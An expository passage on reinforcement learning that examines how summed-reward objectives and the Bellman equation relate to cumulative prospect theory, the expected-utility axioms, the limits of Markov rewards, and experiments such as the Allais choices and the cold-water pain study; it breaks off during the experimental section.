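# Reinforcement learning beyond the sum of rewards: prospect theory and other non-additive preferences

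## Summed rewards and prospect theory

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trying actions, receiving numerical rewards and adjusting its behavior. To compare ways of acting, researchers usually add up the rewards each one earns and average that total over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge risky outcomes differently. They measure a result against a reference point, mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and give rare events more weight than their probabilities warrant.

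A program that times traffic lights or plans a course of pain treatment may therefore maximize a score that does not match the preferences of the people it serves. Whether to change the score, and what would be lost by changing it, depends on how the mathematics relies on summing rewards.

### The decision process and its return

Reinforcement learning problems usually take the form of a Markov decision process (MDP). In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) define an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions and a function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$. This probability depends only on the current state and action. They treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

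One example is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The state is its battery charge, high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go home to recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat, because somebody then has to rescue it.

A policy $\pi$ gives, for each state, the probability of choosing each action. Running a policy produces a trajectory: the full sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step $t$ onward,

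$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is the plain total. Sutton and Barto at first describe the return only as "some specific function of the reward sequence" and then take the sum as the simplest case, so even the textbook leaves the choice in view. The policy's score is its expected return,

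$$J(\pi) = \sum_{\tau} P_\pi(\tau)\, G(\tau),$$

with $\tau$ running over all trajectories and $P_\pi(\tau)$ the probability of each under the policy. Within a trajectory, rewards add. Across trajectories, each probability multiplies its own return and does nothing more. Call a score with both features an additive objective.

### The Bellman equation

Most algorithms in the field rest on a recursion that the mathematician Richard Bellman published in 1957, and the two features do separate work in it. Additivity over time comes in at the start. Since the return is a sum, taking out its first term leaves a smaller return of the same form:

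$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}.$$

Chance has played no part so far. Now let $v_\pi(s)$, the value of state $s$, be the expected return from $s$ under policy $\pi$. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{t+1} \mid S_t = s] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_{t+1} \mid S_t = s].$$

This step needs linearity in probability, and so does the next one, less conspicuously. The expected future return equals the average, over possible next states, of the expected return from each. Averaging inside every branch and then across the branches gives the same number as averaging over whole trajectories in one go, because a trajectory's probability is a product of step probabilities and enters the score only as a multiplier. The Markov property lets $v_\pi(s')$ stand for the continuation from $s'$ however the learner got there. The result is the Bellman equation:

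$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\, r + \gamma v_\pi(s') \,\bigr].$$

Simple changes to the objective can break the Bellman equation. If each trajectory is scored by the square of its return, $(R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1})^2$ contains the cross term $2\gamma R_{t+1} G_{t+1}$, so the value of the future depends on the reward already received. If the probabilities are replaced by a nonlinear function of them, the averages within the branches no longer combine into the overall average. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) warns that the equation "explicitly relies on the assumption of additive returns", and that methods built on it can become inapplicable when a learner has several objectives that make returns non-additive.

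### Why the sum became standard

Counting shows what the recursion saves. A process with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps has about $10^{32}$ possible sequences of states and actions. Dynamic programming works backward from the last step instead, and needs $20 \times 10 \times 4 \times 10 = 8{,}000$ products of a probability and a value. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) sets out the procedure for a "time-separable, additive value function": the values with no steps to go yield the values with one step to go, and so on up. To find the best policy rather than evaluate a given one, the planner takes the best action at each state in place of the policy's average,

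$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\, r + \gamma v_*(s') \,\bigr].$$

The can-collecting robot can illustrate the equation with some invented numbers. A completed search brings 2 cans on average, and a wait brings 1. A search on high charge leaves the charge high nine times in ten, a search on low charge drains the battery four times in ten, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Solving the equations for the two states gives values of about 18.3 for high charge and 16.5 for low. On low charge, recharging is worth 16.5, waiting 15.9 and searching 15.5. Recharging is the best action even though it brings no immediate reward, because the value of high charge includes the cans collected later.

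Credit assignment means tracing long-run results back to single actions, and summing rewards makes it local. The learner can judge an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. Rewards already earned add the same constant to the total for every available action, so they don't affect the comparison. Temporal-difference learning uses this without any model of the environment. After each step, the learner moves its estimate $v(s)$ a little toward $r + \gamma v(s')$. *General non-linear Bellman equations* (2019) traces both dynamic programming and temporal-difference learning to the same recursion.

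In a finite MDP with an additive objective, some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state (and the number of steps left, if the episode has a fixed length). Randomizing between actions cannot improve on the best of them, because the expected return is then a weighted average of their expected returns. The policy doesn't need memory either, since past rewards don't affect which action is best now and the state contains everything else that is relevant. Given the optimal values, one step of dynamic programming yields such a policy, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains for problems with no fixed horizon.

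Large problems remain hard. Sutton and Barto note that backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states, far too many for an exact solution, so practical methods approximate the same recursion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction that runs from first principles to reasoning models, still presents the average of reward plus the discounted value of the next state as the structure behind later sample-based algorithms.

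The reward hypothesis adds a claim about goals to the practical case for summing rewards. In Sutton and Barto's wording, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximizing the expected sum of a scalar signal. This is exactly true only for preferences that satisfy certain axioms, and Kahneman and Tversky's subjects regularly violated some of them.

### Prospect theory by its parts

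Reinforcement learning researchers use the version called cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which Tversky and Kahneman presented in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). They proposed it as a description of how people choose, and expressly not as a norm for how people should choose. Anyone who turns CPT into a training objective adds their own judgment that a machine should serve people's preferences as they actually are.

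Prospect theory measures outcomes from a reference point $x_0$, which might be the status quo or what the person expected. Outcomes above this point count as gains, and outcomes below it count as losses. A utility function assigns a value to the distance from the reference point. The function is concave for gains and convex for losses, which makes the curve S-shaped. This shape expresses diminishing sensitivity, so the step from 10 to 20 matters more than the step from 110 to 120, for both gains and losses. The curve is also steeper below the reference point because of loss aversion, the greater weight given to a loss than to a gain of the same size. In *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026) distinguish diminishing sensitivity, which concerns how the curve bends on each side of the reference point, from loss aversion,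 which concerns how the two sides compare.

The usual formula is a power function in two pieces,

$$u^+(x) = (x - x_0)^{\alpha} \ \text{ for } x \ge x_0, \qquad u^-(x) = \lambda\,(x_0 - x)^{\alpha} \ \text{ for } x \le x_0,$$

with each piece zero outside its range. Neither is ever negative. $u^-$ measures how large a loss feels, and the minus sign comes in later.

Probability weighting is the remaining part. A function $w$ replaces probabilities with decision weights, running from $w(0) = 0$ to $w(1) = 1$, steep near both ends and flat in the middle. Raising the chance of a prize from 0 to 10%, or from 90% to certainty, therefore counts for more than raising it from 30% to 40%. Tversky and Kahneman used

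$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\eta}}{\bigl(p^{\eta} + (1-p)^{\eta}\bigr)^{1/\eta}},$$

with one exponent $\eta$ for gains and another for losses.

To put the parts together, recall that the average of a nonnegative random quantity equals the area under the curve of its probability of exceeding $z$, as $z$ runs from zero upward. The CPT value bends the height of that curve with $w$ before taking the area, does so separately for gains and losses, and subtracts. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, write it for a random outcome $X$ as

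$$\mathbb{C}(X) = \int_0^{\infty} w_+\bigl(P(u^+(X) > z)\bigr)\,dz \;-\; \int_0^{\infty} w_-\bigl(P(u^-(X) > z)\bigr)\,dz.$$

The formula reduces to the ordinary expectation when the reference point is zero, $u^+$ and $u^-$ are the sizes of the gain and loss, and the probabilities are left unchanged.

Sign conventions in this literature are easy to misread. *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth, Jie and colleagues, 2015) subtracts losses in its definition of the value but adds the loss terms in its formula for a finite list of outcomes. That formula is right only if $u^-$ already includes the negative sign.

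Most later work uses the median parameters across the 25 graduate students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment: $\alpha = 0.88$ for both gains and losses, $\lambda = 2.25$, and $\eta = 0.61$ for gains and $0.69$ for losses.

Changing the reference point can reverse the preference between a sure return of 50 and an even chance of 0 or 100, both of which have an expected return of 50. With these parameters and a reference point of 0, the sure return is worth 31.3 and the gamble 24.2, so the sure return is preferred. With a reference point of 100, the same options become a sure loss of 50, worth −70.4, and an even chance of losing 100 or nothing, worth −58.8, so the gamble is preferred. Tversky and Kahneman assign the choice of reference point to an earlier phase, framing, and concede that no formal theory of it exists. The designer of a learning system therefore has to choose the reference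 point, and that choice can change how policies are ranked.

### From single to cumulative probabilities

The 1979 theory applied the weighting function to each outcome's probability separately, which can give a higher score to an option that always pays less. For example, a person might choose between a sure 100 and a gamble that pays 90, 91, 92 and so on up to 99, each with probability one tenth. The weighting function for gains turns 0.1 into about 0.186, so the ten weights add up to 1.86. Even if every prize were only 90, the gamble would score about 98, against 57.5 for the sure 100, so a person who followed the formula would choose the gamble.

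This violates stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if its chance of exceeding $z$ is at least as great for every level $z$, and greater for some $z$. Anyone who prefers more to less should never pick the dominated gamble. Kahneman and Tversky had patched the problem by assuming that people discard visibly dominated options before evaluating the rest.

In 1982 the economist John Quiggin proposed a solution, which was to transform the cumulative distribution instead. Tversky and Kahneman applied his idea to gains and losses separately. The weight of a gain is then $w_+$ of the chance of doing at least that well minus $w_+$ of the chance of doing better. In the gamble above, the sum of the ten weights telescopes to $w_+(1) - w_+(0) = 1$, so the gamble's value cannot exceed that of a sure 99. The integral formula gives a short general proof. If $X$ dominates $Y$, its chance of exceeding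 any given gain is at least as high and its chance of exceeding any given loss is no higher. Since $w_+$ and $w_-$ never decrease, the gain integral is at least as large for $X$ as for $Y$ and the loss integral is no larger, so the value of $X$ is at least that of $Y$.

Cumulative prospect theory, as its inventors admit, can no longer explain why people sometimes choose dominated options when the dominance is hard to see. This is hardly a defect in a training objective. The original theory's trouble with long lists of outcomes would be much worse in that setting, because the return of a long episode can take thousands of different values, each with a tiny probability. If each outcome were weighted separately, a thousand equally likely gains would receive a total weight of more than 14.

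Cumulative weighting overweights only the extreme outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with a die roll in which the player wins the number rolled, in dollars, if it is even and loses that amount if it is odd. Each face has a probability of 0.167. With the median parameters, the best outcome, +6, gets a weight of 0.239, while +4 gets 0.097 and +2 gets 0.085. Among the losses, −5 gets 0.231, −3 gets 0.119 and −1 gets 0.105. The gains add 1.64 and the losses subtract 3.08, so the game has a CPT value of about −1.44, even though its expected value is +$0.50.

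### A five percent chance of 100

The simplest case has one prize: a 5% chance of 100, and otherwise nothing, judged from a reference point of 0. Its expected value is 5. For the CPT value, first weight the probability:

$$w_+(0.05) = \frac{0.05^{0.61}}{\bigl(0.05^{0.61} + 0.95^{0.61}\bigr)^{1/0.61}} \approx \frac{0.161}{1.222} \approx 0.132.$$

The prize has utility $100^{0.88} \approx 57.5$, and the product is about 7.6. That number is in units of utility. To turn it back into money, find the sure amount with the same utility: $7.6^{1/0.88}$, which is about 10. The gamble is worth twice its expected value. (The students in the 1992 experiment went further, with a median of \$14.)

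The same arithmetic for a likely prize, and for losses, gives the following.

| Gamble | Expected value | Decision weight | Equivalent sure amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to gain 100 | 5 | 0.132 | 10.0 |
| 95% chance to gain 100 | 95 | 0.793 | 76.9 |
| 5% chance to lose 100 | −5 | 0.111 | −8.3 |
| 95% chance to lose 100 | −95 | 0.850 | −83.1 |

The same parameters therefore produce risk seeking when a gain is unlikely and risk aversion when it is likely, and the pattern reverses for losses. Tversky and Kahneman connect the low-probability rows with the popularity of lottery tickets and insurance.

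Loss aversion has no effect on the table, because $\lambda$ cancels whenever one pure loss is compared with another, but it does affect mixed gambles. With these parameters, a person would accept an even chance of losing 100 only if the possible gain were at least about 274, which is somewhat more than the two-to-one ratio the subjects asked for.

The weighting formula fits well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and the example is at the edge of that range. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may greatly overweight probabilities below 0.05 or ignore them altogether. Reinforcement learning often has to deal with accidents far rarer than one in twenty, where the standard curve is an extrapolation.

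### Three assumptions that come apart

The expected return $\sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau)$ packs together three assumptions, and a designer can drop any of them while keeping the others.

When rewards are summed over time, only their total matters. The reward sequences 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 have the same undiscounted return, so no function of the total can represent the preferences of someone who cares whether things get better or worse. Representing those preferences requires a trajectory utility, which assigns a number to the whole trajectory.

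Valuing the return $G$ linearly means that the tenth unit of reward is worth as much as the first. A designer can instead keep the sum and the true probabilities but maximize $\mathbb{E}[u(G)]$ for some curved utility function $u$. Deterministic policies still suffice, but they may have to track the reward accumulated so far, because in the same state a learner just short of its reference point may do well to gamble while one safely above it should not. According to *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), linear and exponential functions are the only utilities of the return that have their own Bellman equation. Exponentials work because $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$, so a reward already earned multiplies the value of every continuation by the same factor and does not change their ranking.

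Averaging by true probabilities allows a gamble to be evaluated one stage at a time, but probability weighting does not. Suppose a 5% chance of 100 arrives in two stages, an even chance followed by a one-in-ten chance. Weighting each stage and multiplying gives $0.421 \times 0.186 \approx 0.078$, while weighting the overall 5% chance gives 0.132. The case against randomizing also fails, because it assumes that a coin toss between two actions is worth the average of their values. Lepel and Barakat show that under probability weighting the best policy may have to randomize even when utility is linear.

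Prospect theory itself changes only how the return is valued and how probabilities are weighted. Lepel and Barakat, like Prashanth and colleagues, still add up an episode's rewards first, then apply the reference point, utility function and probability weights to the total.

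## When preferences can be written as a sum of rewards

The strength of the reward hypothesis depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is a policy, with one fixed action for each state, the hypothesis is true but trivial. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) give a reward function that works, with +1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other. But learners in complicated environments seldom find the best policy, so a useful reward function must also rank the imperfect policies they find. For this reason, Skalse and Abate (2024) treat a task as a ranking of all policies in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*.

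On that reading, rewards are a notation for preferences. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to syntax because a reward of 7 has no meaning until it helps to rank one behavior above another. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) gives an example with three trajectories, in which a program succeeds, idles or crashes. A reward function and a discount factor together rank the three trajectories by return, and gambles among them by expected return. The reward hypothesis is the converse claim that, for any ranking of such gambles that expresses a person's goal, some reward function produces that ranking.

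### Four axioms for gambles over trajectories

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (VNM) worked out which rankings of gambles amount to maximizing an expected value. Their theorem places four conditions on the ranking of lotteries, which here are probability distributions over trajectories.

Completeness requires a person to rank any two lotteries, with ties allowed. A person violates it if they cannot say whether a life in medicine would be better than, worse than or exactly as good as a life in music. Transitivity requires a person who prefers A to B and B to C to also prefer A to C. A tenant violates it if they prefer the first flat to the second for its rent, the second to the third for its size, and the third to the first for its location.

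Continuity requires that if success is better than idling and idling is better than crashing, some gamble between success and crashing is exactly as good as idling. A person who would rather idle than accept any risk of a crash, however small, violates continuity.

The independence axiom will matter most for prospect theory. It requires that A is at least as good as B if and only if a chance of A, with some third lottery C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of B with C otherwise. In an example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate. A parent with one cinema ticket and two children may break the axiom for the sake of fairness. The parent doesn't mind which child goes, but would rather toss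 a coin than hand the ticket to either.

A ranking satisfies all four conditions exactly when there is a trajectory utility $u(\tau)$ whose expected value, $\sum_\tau P(\tau)\,u(\tau)$, gives the same ranking. Only the zero point and the unit of $u$ are arbitrary. The conditions don't yet require $u$ to be a sum of rewards over time. The utilities of different trajectories need not be related, and the best action may depend on everything that has happened so far.

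### From a trajectory utility to a sum

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add conditions one at a time. Memorylessness requires that the past not affect the ranking of futures. If two lotteries start from the same state, the one that is better on its own must also be better after any trajectory ending in that state. A diner who prefers fish for dinner after eating meat at lunch, but meat after eating fish, violates this condition.

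Together with the VNM axioms, memorylessness gives the utility a recursive form. Let $t$ be the first transition (a state, an action and the next state) and $\tau$ the rest of the trajectory. Then

$$u(t \cdot \tau) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau), \qquad m(t) > 0.$$

To prove this, we hold $t$ fixed and treat $u(t \cdot \tau)$ as a utility for the continuation $\tau$. Memorylessness implies that it ranks lotteries over continuations the same way $u(\tau)$ does. Two expected-utility functions with the same ranking can differ only in their zero point and unit, so $u(t \cdot \tau) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau)$, where $r(t)$ is the shift in the zero point and $m(t)$ is the change of unit.

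Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call a process with such a utility an affine-reward MDP. Each transition $t$ has a reward and a multiplier $m(t)$ on the utility of everything that follows. A policy that depends only on the current state can still be optimal. Ordinary discounting is the case in which $m(t) = \gamma$ for every transition. Exponential utility of an undiscounted return $G$, $1 - e^{-aG}$, also fits, because a step that adds $r$ to $G$ can be given reward $1 - e^{-ar}$ and multiplier $e^{-ar}$.

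Writing preferences as a plain sum of rewards requires additivity, a stronger condition than memorylessness. It concerns pairs of gambles in which, with probability $p$, the same past leads into a future, and otherwise something unrelated happens. The futures and the unrelated outcomes can differ between the two gambles. Additivity requires that replacing the past in both gambles with another that ends in the same state never changes which gamble is better. This keeps the past from changing how much better one future is than the other, whereas memorylessness only keeps it from changing which future is better.

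Preferences can be memoryless without being additive, as when breakfast affects appetite for lunch. Suppose a large breakfast is worth 1 and a small one 0. Lunch is worth 11 at the better restaurant and 10 at the other, but only a tenth as much after a large breakfast. The better restaurant is the better choice after either breakfast. Yet the large breakfast and the better lunch total only 2.1 (1 + 1.1), while the small breakfast and the worse lunch total 10. If utility were additive, the better breakfast and the better lunch would together always make the better day.

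Additivity forces the multiplier $m(t)$ to be 1. If a fair coin decides between a future $\tau$ and stopping at once, additivity requires the agent to be indifferent between putting the transition $t$ before $\tau$ and putting it before stopping. In utilities, $r(t) + m(t)u(\tau)$ must equal $r(t) + u(\tau)$, so $m(t) = 1$ unless $u(\tau) = 0$. The resulting sum has no discount factor, but Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh bring discounting back by letting the process end with probability $1 - \gamma$ after each step.

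They also consider an even stronger condition, path-obliviousness, under which only the start and end states matter. It suits chess but not figure skating, where judges score the whole performance.

### Discounts that vary from step to step

Some coherent preferences can't be represented with a fixed discount factor. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, imagines a walker who follows a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path and who can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying low has utility 100, staying high 50 and staying in the middle 0, and routes with jumps have their own utilities. When Pitis fits rewards to the best behavior with $\gamma = 0.9$, staying high gets a value of −30 and staying in the middle −20, which reverses their order. The same reversal occurs for every fixed discount factor below 1.

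Pitis proposes seven axioms, including the VNM conditions and time consistency, which requires today's ranking of plans for tomorrow to agree with tomorrow's ranking. Someone who sets an alarm for six but prefers to keep sleeping when it rings violates time consistency. Preferences that satisfy the axioms can be represented by a reward and a discount factor that depends on the state and action. The discount factor may exceed 1 at some steps, provided that the weight on future rewards shrinks toward zero in the long run. For any fixed discount factor, Pitis also constructs rewards that keep the best policy best and give it the correct utility. Ranking errors then occur only among inferior policies, but a learner usually has to choose between inferior policies.

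Pitis also doubts whether trajectories are the right things to rank. A trajectory records what happened but not what might have happened. Someone who narrowly avoided a crash while driving may still care that they could have crashed, and it is then unclear why their ranking of trajectories should satisfy independence. Pitis instead ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy, for which all the uncertainty is still unresolved. The drawback is that nobody ever observes a person choosing between pairs with different starting states.

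Bowling and colleagues still use lotteries over histories but replace the conditions on time with a single axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. When $\gamma = 1$, the axiom says that if a coin toss will decide between two histories, and one of them must be delayed by an extra step, a person should be indifferent about which one, however much better one history is than the other. In general, an extra step $t$ must scale every difference in value between histories by the same factor $\gamma(t)$. A person breaks the axiom if a week's wait makes the difference between two desserts negligible but leaves the difference between two diagnoses unchanged.

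They prove that a preference satisfies this axiom and the four VNM axioms exactly when it can be represented by a reward and a discount of at most 1, both depending only on the latest transition. The paper comes with a version of the theorem in Lean, a proof-checking language. Given the VNM axioms, temporal indifference with $\gamma = 1$ is equivalent to additivity. The theorem covers episodic, discounted and average-reward problems, because one policy counts as better than another when it is ahead at every horizon beyond some point.

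### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

A reward is Markov if it depends only on the latest transition. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is a program on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

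Their smallest interesting example has two states with two actions in each, and the program should choose each action exactly once. Similarly, a walker might want to go out by one road and back by the other, in either order. Suppose the two roads are worth $f_1$ and $f_2$ on the way out and $g_1$ and $g_2$ on the way back. The acceptable walks are then worth $f_1 + g_2$ and $f_2 + g_1$, and the unacceptable ones $f_1 + g_1$ and $f_2 + g_2$. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable walks cannot both be worth more than the unacceptable ones.

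Inexpressible tasks are common even in tiny environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, they found some sets that no Markov reward expresses. They also give an efficient test, based on linear programming, that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The designer has to know the environment to use this test. A task may be expressible in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them.

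Some counterexamples are more damaging than others. In one, the acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in a state that the program never reaches. Bowling and colleagues rule out such preferences from the start, since both policies produce identical histories. The two-road task is a real exception, and it violates temporal indifference.

A cautious designer may prefer a policy that reliably returns 5 to one that returns 11 or 0 with equal chances, although the second averages 5.5. The usual way to express this preference is to maximize a concave function of the return. Skalse and Abate prove that switching to another reward function can't achieve the same effect. If two Markov rewards with the same discount factor, at least 0.5, rank all trajectories alike, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant (an affine transformation). Another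 reward therefore can't reproduce the exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utilities that economists use for risk aversion.

A function $f(G)$ of the return can be written as a sum of step rewards only if $f$ is a straight line. This is easiest to see without discounting. If $f(G)$ is such a sum, a step that raises the return by a given amount must increase $f$ equally, whatever rewards the other steps bring, and only a straight line has that property. Exponential utility does have a Bellman equation, but its multiplier varies with the reward, unlike a fixed discount factor.

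The same paper shows that a Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Such a reward cannot represent a preference for helping the worst-served objective, or for putting safety strictly before speed, except where the objectives do not conflict.

Even a weighted sum causes trouble when the objectives discount the future differently. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, considers a person who each day either plays, for a reward of 0.5 discounted at 0.5 a day, or works, for a reward of 0.3 discounted at 0.9. Adding the two values gives:

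| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Tomorrow the person faces the same choice and again decides to play first. They end up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

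Pitis generalizes the example. Suppose the combined preference satisfies the VNM axioms and time consistency, and is indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value must then be a weighted sum of the objectives' values. Expanding both sides by one step of the Bellman recursion shows that the combined discount factor must equal each objective's discount factor, which is impossible if those differ.

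The solution is to make the weights depend on the past by multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount factor at every step. After one day of play, play has weight 0.5 and work has weight 0.9. Playing once more before working is now worth $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 2.70 = 2.68$, and working at once is worth $0.9 \times 3.00 = 2.70$, so the person starts work. Pitis's method needs only one extra number per objective in the state.

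### Putting the history into the state

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can use the same remedy everywhere. If the state records the whole history, a reward may depend on anything that has happened while still depending only on the latest state. Bowling and colleagues give the formula. For a history $h$ followed by a transition $t$, pay the change in utility,

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

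Along a trajectory the intermediate terms cancel, leaving $u(\tau)$ minus the utility of the empty history, which is constant. Giving zero reward until the end and then a reward of $u(\tau)$ has the same effect. The four VNM axioms are now enough to write the preferences as a sum of rewards, because only one past leads to each state and memorylessness therefore adds no restriction.

Prospect theory provides an example of such rewards. Suppose the utility function from the 1992 experiment, with a reference point of 0, is applied to the total. A gain of 10 at the start raises utility from 0 to 7.6, so the step reward is 7.6. The same gain after a loss of 10 raises utility from −17.1 to 0, so the step reward is 17.1. A reward on histories can assign both amounts to the same transition, but a Markov reward on the original states cannot. The two-road task, the procrastinator's plan and the concave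 utilities of the return can all be handled the same way. Skalse and Abate note a related exception to their own theorem: in a tree-shaped environment, where a single path leads to each state, a Markov reward can reproduce any transformation of the return.

The construction also appears in work on language models, where the history is the text so far. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) splits any score for a finished response into increments. Each increment is the score of one prefix minus the score of the previous prefix.

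If rewards depend on the full history, the designer loses most of the benefit of using states. The number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode, and a full history never recurs within an episode, so a learner that treats each one separately cannot apply what it learned from one to another. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. Bowling and colleagues point out that a program with limited memory may be unable to compute them. In practice, a much smaller summary of the history, such as the reward accumulated so far, is often enough.

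### The Allais choices

No amount of memory removes a second limit. Let $r(h)$ be any reward on histories, and let $h_k$ be the first $k$ steps of trajectory $\tau$. The expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_k r(h_k)\Bigr] = \sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\,U(\tau), \qquad U(\tau) = \sum_k r(h_k).$$

However elaborate the reward, it gives each trajectory one fixed number. The objective multiplies each number by the trajectory's probability and adds the results, so it is linear in the probabilities and always satisfies the independence axiom, which probability weighting violates.

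In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais described choices that violate independence. Kahneman and Tversky used a version with smaller sums in 1979, in which people choose between A and B, and between C and D. The last column applies their median parameters from 1992 with a reference point of 0.

| Gamble | Expected value | CPT value |
|---|---|---|
| A: 2,400 for certain | 2,400 | 943 |
| B: 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing | 2,409 | 871 |
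| C: 34% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing | 816 | 320 |
| D: 33% chance of 2,500, otherwise nothing | 825 | 327 |

Of their subjects, 82% chose A over B and 83% chose D over C. No utility function allows both choices. Preferring A to B means

$$u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.66\,u(2400) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

and subtracting $0.66\,u(2400)$ from both sides leaves $0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0)$. Preferring D to C means $0.33\,u(2500) + 0.67\,u(0) > 0.34\,u(2400) + 0.66\,u(0)$. Subtracting $0.66\,u(0)$ gives the same inequality with the sign reversed.

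Cumulative prospect theory predicts both choices because the weighting function is steep near certainty. Lowering the chance of a prize from 100% to 99% reduces its decision weight by 0.088, while lowering it from 34% to 33% reduces the weight by only 0.005. This difference does not depend on the curvature of the utility function.

Playing the gambles in two stages shows why a record of the past does not help. A first draw ends the gamble with probability 66%. Otherwise the person chooses between 2,400 for certain and a 33-in-34 chance of 2,500. The two problems differ only in what the first draw would have paid if it had ended the gamble, which is 2,400 in one and nothing in the other. By the time the person chooses, that payment can no longer happen, so a history of events does not include it. Unrealized outcomes like this made Pitis wary of ranking trajectories.

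A defender of expected utility can try to add more to the record of what happened. If the record includes the fact that the person gave up a certain 2,400, then ending with nothing after giving it up can have a lower utility than ending with nothing otherwise, and both choices fit. But the designer must then write the rejected alternatives into the utility for every new set of options, and the fix fails for randomized policies. If a program has three actions that pay 0, 2,400 and 2,500 for certain, the four gambles become four ways of randomizing among those actions in a single environment. All four are mixtures of the same three histories, and no reward on those histories ranks A above B and D above C.

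This refutes the reward hypothesis only if the Allais choices express what people want, rather than mistakes in pursuing it. Bowling and colleagues distinguish a goal from the behavior people show in pursuing it, and their theorem assumes that goals themselves can be stated rationally. A designer who accepts this assumption can leave out the decision weights and keep a reward. Abel and Ho leave open which axioms a goal should satisfy.

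A designer who accepts the weights as part of the preference needs an objective that depends on the whole probability distribution over trajectories, but objectives that general are hard to optimize. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives by the rankings of policies that each can produce. The most expressive ones can produce every ranking that those below them can, but Subramani, Williams and colleagues suspect that none of these is tractable to optimize in general.

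## Experiments on whether people value outcomes additively

Two groups of experiments test whether people value outcomes additively. Studies of pain and pleasure over time test whether an episode is worth the sum of its moments, and studies of gambles test whether people weight outcomes by their probabilities. These two assumptions are independent, so each has to be tested separately.

### Pain that ends gently

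If an episode's value is the discounted sum of its rewards and every painful moment has a negative reward, adding a painful moment at the end must make the episode worse, whatever the discount factor. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman et al., 1993) tested this prediction on 32 male students. In the short trial, each student held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds as the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most students found less painful but still unpleasant. Half the students had the long trial first. Each then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

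Most of them knew which trial had lasted longer, but this had little to do with their choices. Choice correlated at 0.80 with a student's judgment of which trial had caused less discomfort overall, and at only 0.16 with his judgment of duration. Of the 21 students who felt clear relief as the water warmed, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly between the two.

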